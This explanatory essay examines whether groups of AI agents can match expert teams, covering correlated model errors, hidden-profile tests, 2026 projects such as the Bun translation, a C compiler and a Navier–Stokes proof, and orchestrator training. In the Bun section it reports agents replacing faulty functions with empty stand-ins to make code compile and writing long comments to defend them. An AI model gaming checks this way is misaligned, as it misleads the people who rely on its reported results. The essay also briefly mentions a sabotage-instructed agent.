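Most groups fall somewhere in between. Let r be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always go wrong together. Give each judge a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the probability of a right answer. Each score then has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has a covariance of r × p(1 − p). The average score of n judges therefore has a variance of

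p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average score of m independent judges has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of any two copies of a model have a correlation of r, then n copies are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. When r is 0.3, a hundred copies are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about three. Even a million copies can't be equivalent to more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

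The effective number doesn't determine how often the majority is right. As *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains, the errors of separate copies are correlated because some questions are harder for the model than others. The majority of a large group gives the model's most common answer, so voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on the rest. The table shows two invented tests with yes-or-no questions.

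| | Easier questions | Harder questions | One copy | Majority of very many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 60% of the test, right 90% of the time | 40% of the test, right 40% of the time | 70% | 60% |
| Test B | 80% of the test, right 82% of the time | 20% of the test, right 21% of the time | 70% | 80% |

In both tests the correlation is just under 0.3, so a hundred copies are equivalent to about three independent ones. But voting lowers the score in one test and raises it in the other.

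### How often models make the same mistakes

Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas nine equally good independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best model beat the vote.

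Kohli estimated that groups of people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same tasks. This comparison favours people, because their majority answer counted as the correct one. Kohli also drew ten answers at random for each question instead of following ten individuals, which hides any mistakes that particular people tend to share.

The errors of three models in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Each model was right about 82% of the time. A majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent, but the actual vote was right 83% of the time.

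The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second, after allowing for their other features. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Some of this may be due to faulty questions, since accurate models that agree on a "wrong" answer may be right.

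In Kohli's test, too, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company (about 0.44) than between models from different companies (0.39). But the test included only two same-company pairs, and each consisted of different models, not copies of one model.

Copies appear to be more alike. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, which answered questions and then discussed them for two rounds. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the 30 copies counted as about 1.2 agents. They already gave nearly identical answers before the discussion, so discussion was not the main cause. On hard arithmetic problems, which have many possible wrong answers, 30 copies that each reviewed only their own work counted as about six agents, while 30 that debated counted as 1.8.

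The figure of 1.2 exaggerates the problem because it measures how similar the answers are, including the right ones, so thirty copies that all knew the right answer would count as one. However, Bertalanič and Fortuna also looked at whether the copies were right on the same questions, and by that measure too the effective number soon stopped growing.

Debate did not make the groups more accurate either. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 10% to between 26% and 28% whether the copies saw each other's answers or only their own earlier ones, so the gain apparently came from having a second try.

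Shared mistakes matter most when one copy checks another's work. Suppose a designer and a checker who repeats the designer's calculations each get 10% of them wrong, and a mistake survives when both get the same calculation wrong. If their errors are independent, mistakes survive in 1% of the calculations. This rises to 3.7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and to 6.4% if the correlation is 0.6. A copy is still a useful checker, but much less useful than its own accuracy suggests.

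### Similar choices in open-ended work

Copies also tend to make similar choices when there is no single right answer. Anthropic asked 30 agents running on the same model to build a game together and started them all at once. Eighteen created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another run, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive. Over half chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned each other.

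Identical branch names are easy to prevent by starting the agents one at a time or giving them different tasks. Similar projects are a bigger problem for research, where a team may need to try several approaches because nobody knows which will work. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this because they will have different contexts, but still much less than people would.

Researchers disagree about how uniform the output of language models is. In a 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind", in which different models give much the same answers to creative requests. For example, they reported that metaphors about time fell into two groups, the river and the weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses,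 but the rest contained many other images, and changing the prompt reliably made the responses more varied. They also objected that Jiang and colleagues had no human responses for comparison.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers from 23 models with people's answers in 13 languages and found that the models' answers were more alike in every language. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, two answers from one model scored 0.857 on average, and answers from two different models scored 0.750. These scores partly reflect a shared writing style, so they don't prove that the ideas were equally similar. But copies of one model seem to have a strong default choice, and an operator who wants variety has to ask for it.

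### What role instructions change

The simplest way to ask for variety is to give each copy a different role, such as soils engineer or vibration specialist. In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues found that telling a model to act as an expert usually improved its performance or made no significant difference. Irrelevant details in the role description could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), Hu and colleagues found that expert roles help with some kinds of task but make models worse at recalling facts. This loss of recall is discouraging for anyone who hopes to turn a general model into a specialist by instruction.

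A role that adds no knowledge could still make a group more varied. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups whose members had different roles with groups whose members shared one role, using the same three small models in both. With 16 agents voting on school mathematics problems, different roles raised the score from 89.7% to 92.1%. Most of the gains when agents voted were between two and four points. The scores are consistent with a set of 126 questions, so a gain of three points would be about four questions.

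Yang and colleagues claim that two diverse agents can match or beat 16 identical ones. Their diverse agents may differ in model and tools as well as role, and different roles alone don't seem to be enough. On the mathematics problems, two agents with different roles scored 87.3% by voting, while 16 agents with the same role scored 89.7%. On a set of science questions, the scores were 81.8% and 84.9%.

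In Kohli's tests, rewording the instructions left the effective number of judges at 2.2, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Kohli didn't test expert roles. Roles probably help most in dividing up the work, so that one copy checks the foundations while another checks the vibration, even if both have the same knowledge.

### When each copy knows something different

Separate contexts create real differences between copies, but the group benefits only if its members share what they know and act on it.

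Psychologists have studied this in people since 1985 with a test called a hidden profile. Suppose four engineers are choosing between two sites for the footbridge. All four know that the north site is cheaper and closer to the road. One also knows that its soil is weak, another that it floods, and a third that a pipeline crosses it. Together these facts favour the south site, but each engineer alone would choose the north. Human groups often choose wrongly in these tests. A 2012 meta-analysis, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that they spend much more time discussing what everybody knows than what only one member knows.

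Anthropic ran tests of this kind on groups of four agents, 400 times for each model. The agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two investments, and voted after a discussion. Groups of Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the facts that every agent had pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

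Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found a similar gap using 65 tests and 15 older models. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. They also compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4.1 agents on three of the tests.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
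|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. People therefore have this weakness too, and a human team is an imperfect standard for judging agents.

The agents mainly had trouble sharing facts, not using them. When Li and colleagues made every agent state all its facts in its first message, GPT-4.1's score on 18 tests rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. A less drastic rule, which required each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, raised the score to 80.0%. Merely telling the agents to share everything was less effective, with a score of 46.7% on a smaller set of tests.

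A harness can easily enforce such a rule, which helps anyone building a team of agents. But these agents each had only a few facts. An agent that has worked on a bridge for a month can't put everything it has read into one message, and it may be unable to identify which detail a colleague needs. Larger groups also did worse. Discussion improved the score by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the groups worked on different tests.

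Mythos 5's score suggests that better models may overcome much of this problem by themselves. Anthropic found that its more generally able models performed better. Li and colleagues found no reliable pattern of this kind among the models they tested, so ability alone may not explain why Mythos 5 did so well.

### One model that already knows enough

Supporters of the copying view can reply that a group of agents has less need to pool expertise. People specialise because nobody has time to learn everything. Anthropic says that agents have a breadth of knowledge "surpassing any person", and Patel expects developers to train a single model to PhD level in every relevant field. A copy that knows about both soils and vibration doesn't have to ask a colleague how one affects the other.

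The hidden-profile results partly support this reply. A single agent given all the facts is nearly always right, so that is the best approach when the facts fit into one agent's context. Copies would be needed only to add working hours and to read more material than one context can hold.

The reply is weaker where the model's knowledge has gaps, because every copy has the same gaps. Repeated attempts can bring out knowledge that the model has but doesn't reliably use, as in the web-search tests where eight attempts found many more answers than one. But they can't supply a specialist's unpublished experience if it was never in the training data.

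A model with broad knowledge can also have gaps that are hard to see from outside. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, but for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Some of the additional correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the best model may still have lacked knowledge that others had, and a team made up only of its copies would have had no way to find this out.

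### Mixing models from different developers

An operator can try to fill these gaps by combining models from several developers. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that this helps a little. On difficult multiple-choice questions, a group of copies of one small model could count as at most 1.2 agents, however large the group, and a mixture of three models as at most 1.9. On the arithmetic problems, the limit for debating groups rose from 1.8 to 2.9. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) reports that teams picked partly for how differently their members err did better than teams picked only for their members' individual quality.

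But a more varied group also needs a way to identify which member is right. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3%, well below the best single model, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Discussion doesn't solve this problem either. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, formed teams of four from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and gave them questions from five standard tests. The teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The other members looked for a compromise between the expert's view and their own instead of deferring to it, and larger teams did this more. Earlier research found that human teams usually do as well as their expert once they know who it is. The AI teams' habit of compromise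 did, however, keep an agent with instructions to sabotage the team from doing much damage.

The need to recognise the right answer may also explain why studies of mixed groups have had conflicting results. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a mixture of models gave better answers than any single model. In 2025, the developers of a method called Self-MoA found that copies of one model did better than a mixture. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that the result depends on how the group reaches its final answer. A good judge can pick the best of several varied answers, but has little to choose from when all the answers come from copies of one model. Mixed groups should therefore be most useful where somebody can easily test the results, as in many cyberattacks.

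Mixing models can also make it harder for agents to work together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six mixed teams of three with teams of copies of each model. All six mixed teams coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although most did better on the basic tasks. Five of the six scored within a point of the single-model teams overall, so the gains and losses from mixing roughly cancelled out on that benchmark.

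## What groups of agents have done on long projects

Controlled studies of agent groups mostly use short tasks and a handful of agents. In 2026, companies ran dozens or thousands of agents on projects that lasted from half a day to about two weeks. These projects are closer to the work of an expert team but weaker as experiments. Hardly any had a control group, most came from companies that sell the models, and companies have little reason to publish failures. The results depended on how closely the parts of the work were connected and how easily somebody could check whether the result was right.

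### Searching for software flaws

Searching for security flaws needs little coordination, because an agent that misses a flaw in one file does not affect another agent's search of the next. Anthropic gave 45 copies of its model Mythos Preview the same instruction to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents coordinated on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were real and new. People chose the projects but did not assign the work.

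The group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about one per 100,000 tokens. Anthropic compared this with a simpler method, in which independent agents each searched an assigned section of the code. These agents found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, or one per 310,000. But about half of the flaws the group found were outside the core sections that the independent agents had to search. Inside those sections, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token.

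The group's advantage therefore came largely from choosing where to look. An operator could give independent agents the same freedom, but copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so many of them might search the same files, which a forum helps to prevent. The agents in the group also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

Anthropic describes the two methods as largely complementary because only 12 flaws were found by both, but those 12 are more than half of the 21 that the independent agents found. The choice of model also made a large difference. A group of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws, less than a sixth of Mythos Preview's total, although the two groups may have used different numbers of tokens.

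Anthropic doesn't report how long the search took, what it cost, how long human security researchers would have needed, or how many of the 266 flaws a person confirmed. If the agent that made the final decisions ran on the same model as the agents that searched for flaws, it may have made the same mistakes they did and accepted some wrong findings.

### Translating Bun

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, had long had problems with memory errors. The programming language Rust prevents many of these errors because its compiler rejects code that contains them. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that this took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three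 engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in 2025 and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral judge of its model.

The work was easier to divide than its size suggests. The new program took its structure from the old one, so the agents did not have to design it.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then went through the code and wrote a second guide, on how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory. Sumner tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

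He ran about 50 workflows, each working through a list of similar tasks. Typically one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Up to 64 agents worked at once. After the translation, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which became another list of tasks.

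Two minutes into the main run, agents began to undo each other's unsaved work because they shared one copy of the repository. Sumner changed the workflow to forbid the commands that caused this. Later, when he asked the agents to make the code compile, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Both times he changed the process instead of fixing the code by hand. He spent most of the 11 days watching for such problems, so he did much of the coordination himself.

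The final step was to run Bun's automated test suite, which makes more than a million individual checks. The suite is written in a third language, so it works equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner adopted the Rust version once it had passed every test on all six platforms. The reviewers and the tests still missed 19 known faults that the old version did not have, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on millions of devices, now contains the Rust version.

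If 64 agents had run for all 11 days, they would have worked about 17,000 hours. If Sumner worked ten hours a day, he spent about one hour on the project for every 150 of theirs. That is very little supervision compared with the earlier budget example, which assumed one hour of review for every twenty agent-hours. The test suite is probably the main reason there was so little. The ratio leaves out the time people spent finding and fixing faults afterwards.

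Epoch AI's researchers assumed a rate of $50 to $100 an hour for a software engineer. At that rate, three engineers would have earned $300,000 to $600,000 in a year, roughly two to four times what the agents cost. The time saved probably mattered more, because Sumner's team couldn't have put off its other work for a year and would have kept the old version without the agents.

Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, so he was the specialist, and the agents replaced the colleagues he would have needed. Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons describes the opposite case, in which AI replaces the specialist.

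### Building a C compiler

In February 2026, sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 built a new compiler for the programming language C, which translates C code into processor instructions. Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the copies wrote 100,000 lines in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The project took two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). The compiler can build Linux 6.9, the core of an operating system, for three families of processor. At $50 to $100 an hour, $20,000 would pay one engineer for five to ten weeks.

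The parts of a compiler depend closely on each other because each stage has to pass its output to the next in an agreed form. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated their changes through a shared repository. But they didn't have to work out what the compiler should do, because C has a published standard. Anyone can test a compiler by compiling an existing program and running it. Many C compilers are also public, so the model's training data probably included several.

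Carlini describes the agents as working without active human intervention. *Link* (2026), a short summary of his account, notes that he first had to design and build the harness, tests and feedback they relied on. The compiler also has limitations he could not fix, such as the lack of a part that handles 16-bit code.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). Lattner concluded that AI now automates the implementation of software, which makes its design and long-term care more important.

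### Solving a famous problem in mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its agents had proved that such a flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time if a smooth force acts on the fluid. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

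The steps of a proof depend on each other, so one false step can invalidate everything after it. The search for a proof is much easier to divide among agents, because each can try a different approach and only one has to succeed.

OpenAI's staff directed this search. They started agents on all the open Millennium problems and on some easier ones, and gave separate groups versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that pointed towards opposite answers. One of the easier problems was a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution.

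They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on to the others. The group that found the proof, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, received this kind of guidance. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes OpenAI's mathematicians as directing the agents.

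The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Work on the problem took roughly 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. It is very unlikely that each agent read every message. If a message averaged 100 tokens, each agent would have had to read 270 million tokens, about twenty times what a typical agent wrote. Most agents probably worked with a small part of what the group knew, but OpenAI doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents divided the work.

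OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), which is more than the prize is worth. The company also used more than half of its 300 billion tokens on other problems, and the only other solution it announced at the time was for the Euler equations. Nobody has tested whether a single agent could have found the proof. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. A large group may therefore be the only practical way to get a result within a week, even if it wastes most of its effort.

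### Checking the proof

After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours writing and checking a version in Lean, a language in which software can verify every logical step. As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains, Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem.

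Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so the Lean check doesn't show that the written proof is correct. The mismatch may not matter much for the result itself. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported in November that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

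When OpenAI announced the Navier-Stokes result, nobody had independently verified it and the Clay Institute had not accepted it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. A team of human mathematicians would normally have also explained the ideas behind its proof.

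Experts also disagree about how much the proof settles. Scientific American reported that the proof solves the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but relies on an external force that many experts would leave out. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published another proof, which they say doesn't need the force, but nobody outside their team had yet confirmed it.

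In October, OpenAI made its next claim about a Millennium problem, announcing a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten said he believed ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, the obstacle was a shortage of one kind of specialist, which copies of a scarce expert could relieve. Anthropic's weapons threshold concerns the same kind of shortage.

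Even with a mechanical check, experts had to judge what the agents had achieved on the Yang–Mills problem. Five physicists whom OpenAI had recruited accepted the result after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, rejects OpenAI's description of the result, arguing in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof.

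### Reproducing published research

In machine learning, an experiment may run for hours before it shows that an earlier step was wrong, and it often doesn't show which one. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, a harness designed for this kind of work. Brilliantov and colleagues also tested it. An orchestrator calls on specialist agents to read a paper, plan the work, write code and run experiments. The agents record their plans, results and failures in shared files, so later agents can see what earlier ones tried.

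Chen and colleagues had AiScientist reproduce 20 published papers from scratch, with 24 hours and one graphics processor for each. It earned 34% of the available points with the model GLM-5 and 31% with Gemini 3 Flash, about ten percentage points more than simpler harnesses with the same models. Model usage cost $12 to $16 per paper. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the reproductions.

In an earlier study that Chen and colleagues cite, leading PhD-level researchers earned 41% when given 48 hours. At $50 to $100 an hour, that time would cost $2,400 to $4,800. AiScientist came fairly close to the human score for less than 1% of that amount, excluding processor rental. Both the people and the agents earned less than half of the points. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different studies and the people had twice as long.

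Much of AiScientist's success seems to come from its agents' shared files. Without them, its score on the papers fell by 6.4 points. On a second test, a set of data-prediction competitions, the share of entries good enough for a medal fell from 82% to 50%. The losses were largest in the later rounds of improvement, when the agents had to build on earlier results. A single agent might also benefit from such files, so these results don't show that dividing the work among specialists helps.

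### Building a game

Anthropic also gave groups of 10 to 80 agents the much more open task of creating a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. The parts of a game depend on each other. For example, a new character has to fit the story, the map and the rules. The agents had no existing game to copy and no automatic test of their game's quality. Each group had 12 hours and worked through a shared forum and repository.

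All the games were bad. They ran at the wrong speed for human players, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic concluded that its models have poor taste in this area and need a lot of human direction.

Anthropic measured how well the agents coordinated by the share of their proposed changes that ended up in the shared version of the game. For the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, this share fell steeply as the groups grew. Their groups of 80 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

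Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but mainly because the agents avoided each other. For these two models, Anthropic found that very little of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. Only Sonnet 5 completed most of its changes while working extensively on shared files.

Giving the agents a structure made little difference. Anthropic told some groups to form teams, told others which teams to form (such as programming, artistic direction and play testing), and put a chief executive agent in charge of a third set. All three kinds of group produced poor games. A chief executive agent that runs on the same model as the other agents presumably judges games as poorly as they do.

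Merging changes successfully was not enough either, since the newer models did this and their games were still bad. However, Anthropic doesn't report how a single agent or a group of people would have done, and eighty strangers might also have made a bad game in 12 hours.

### What the successful projects had in common

The table compares the six main projects by how much their parts depended on each other and by how people or software could check the result.

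| Project | Dependence between the parts | What people supplied | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw search | Very little | The choice of software to search | An agent judged each finding |
| Bun translation | Moderate, with a structure already in place | The old program, a guide and frequent corrections | Over a million automatic checks |
| C compiler | Close, but the design is well known | The goal, the harness and the tests | Compile existing programs and run them |
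| Navier–Stokes proof | Complete in the proof, little in the search | The problem, the division into groups and the exchange of ideas | Lean, then experts |
| Reproducing papers | Close, with slow feedback | The papers | Run the code, then a model grades the work |
| Fantasy game | Close, with no existing design | A brief description | Play the game |

The compiler worked even though its parts depended on each other far more than the flaw searches did. Opus 4.6 built it with 16 agents but was also one of the two models that coordinated worst on the game, so the model alone can't explain the difference in results. The compiler project had a known design and a good set of tests, which the game lacked. The compiler project also had two weeks instead of 12 hours and used a different harness, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

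Research on smaller groups suggests that some programming tasks don't suit a group even when tests can check the work. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained up to nine agents to work together and found that using a group helped most on knowledge work that could be divided, but did not help on coding benchmarks.

In every successful project, people chose the goal and the agents started with clear criteria for success. Those criteria can depend on a great deal of earlier human work. Sumner's agents needed few hours of supervision partly because his team had already spent years building Bun and its tests. Counting only the 11 days therefore understates how much the agents relied on human experts.

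Agents could probably write specifications and tests for many programs too, as supporters of the copying view can reply. But tests written by copies of the same model may miss the mistakes that model tends to make. The game also shows that some goals are hard to turn into a test.

The fact that people chose the goals is not very reassuring for a capability threshold, because an attacker already has a goal. An attacker also doesn't need a group that can work without any expert. Sumner used up to 64 agents at a time and finished in 11 days what he thinks would have taken three engineers about a year. The need for work that is easy to check is a more serious limit, at least for weapons, because their designs need laboratory tests.

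## Whether coordination can itself be automated

People did much of the coordination in the long projects of 2026. Sumner changed his agents' workflow when they began to undo each other's work, and OpenAI's staff carried ideas from one group of agents to another. If a model could also do this coordination, a group of agents would come much closer to replacing a team.

### The parts of coordination

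*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct other agents, gives the orchestrator four jobs: planning the task, creating subagents, coordinating them and combining their results. The manager of the footbridge firm also settles arguments between engineers, finds someone to check the calculations and decides when the design is finished. Her work starts only after the client has decided to build a bridge.

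The table divides coordination into eight tasks. It includes Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and General Reasoning's Avalon-M1-Mini, which both learned to coordinate through training.

| Task | At the footbridge firm | Can a model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Deciding that the town needs a bridge | Little evidence. People chose the goal in every successful project |
| Dividing the work | Giving the deck to one engineer and the piers to another | Yes, if the parts are fairly independent. Kimi K2.5 and Avalon-M1-Mini both do this |
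| Assigning roles | Choosing who checks the calculations | Yes. Both systems make up roles to suit the task |
| Passing on information | Telling the foundations engineer that the deck is heavier | Unreliably. Most models did badly on hidden-profile tests, though Mythos 5 did much better |
| Resolving conflicts | Settling whether to use steel or timber | Mythos 5 nearly always reaches a truce, sometimes after using force |
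| Integrating the parts | Making the foundations match the deck | Yes for research reports, but results for software are mixed |
| Reviewing | Repeating the calculations | Yes, but a copy may make the same mistakes as the author |
| Stopping | Declaring the design finished | Partly. A deadline, a test or a rule in the harness often ends the work |

Ordinary software can do some of this work instead of a model. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, the harness gives an agent a new role, new tools and new instructions with each assignment. An agent that has finished a task keeps its record of the work and becomes a reviewer the next time it is idle. The harness also controls when the group may stop. It unlocks the orchestrator's tool for sending the final report only after the other agents finish or a time limit runs out.

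People wrote these rules once, and the harness can apply them to any number of questions, which takes far less human time than supervising each project. But rules that suit a research question may not suit a compiler or a bridge. A model that learned to coordinate might adapt better.

### Training only the orchestrator

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores. When a group of agents works on a task, it is hard to tell whose choices led to the score. A team's bridge design may win a competition despite a poor vibration analysis, or lose despite excellent foundations. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

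Moonshot avoided the problem by training only the orchestrator. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the subagents ran on earlier versions of the model, whose weights stayed fixed. Moonshot treated their outputs as outside information, like the contents of a web page, so training could improve how the orchestrator divided the work without changing how well the subagents did it.

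The reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (subagents started) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

Moonshot added the first part because orchestrators tended to do everything themselves, which it calls serial collapse. But rewarding an orchestrator for starting subagents encourages it to start many that have nothing useful to do. The second part counters this by rewarding completed subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training only the quality of the result counted.

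Moonshot also limited the group's critical steps, which measure how long the group takes rather than how much work it does in total. For each stage of a task, these are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose an orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 20, 30 and 50 steps, and then one step to combine their reports. The group takes 102 steps but only 1 + 50 + 1 = 52 critical steps. Dividing the same work into parts of 33, 33 and 34 steps lowers the critical steps to 36. Adding more subagents would lower the count only if they shortened the longest part.

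Moonshot chose tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources or reading a large collection of documents, but never instructed the model to use subagents.

The trained system can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls without predefined roles, according to the announcement on Kimi's website. On BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts, it scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for Kimi K2.5 working alone. Most of this gain may come from keeping each agent's context short, since a single agent that discarded its history when it grew too long scored 74.9%. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many items of information, the group scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%. The group also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster.

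Critical steps count only the slowest subagent, so these comparisons don't hold total compute equal. They also don't show how much the training added, since an untrained orchestrator with the same subagents might have beaten a single agent too. Moonshot does report that accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, lists Kimi K2.5 as the only industrial system in its collection whose developer explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator this way. It also notes Moonshot's claim that the next version, K2.6, can run up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps. These figures show how much work an orchestrator can start, but they don't measure how well it can combine the results.

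### Training a whole organisation

Kimi's subagents return a result and then stop running, so they never have to settle a disagreement or build on each other's unfinished work. Avalon-M1-Mini, which Zarov and colleagues presented in November 2026, learned to do both because its agents were all trained together.

At the start of a task, a chief agent plans an organisation. It hires up to eight specialists, writes their job descriptions and chooses their tools, and it can fire or replace them later. All the agents run on the same weights. They share files, an archive for longer documents and a message board. For each channel on the board, an agent can choose to receive full posts, short previews or nothing. Agents can also read each other's complete working records.

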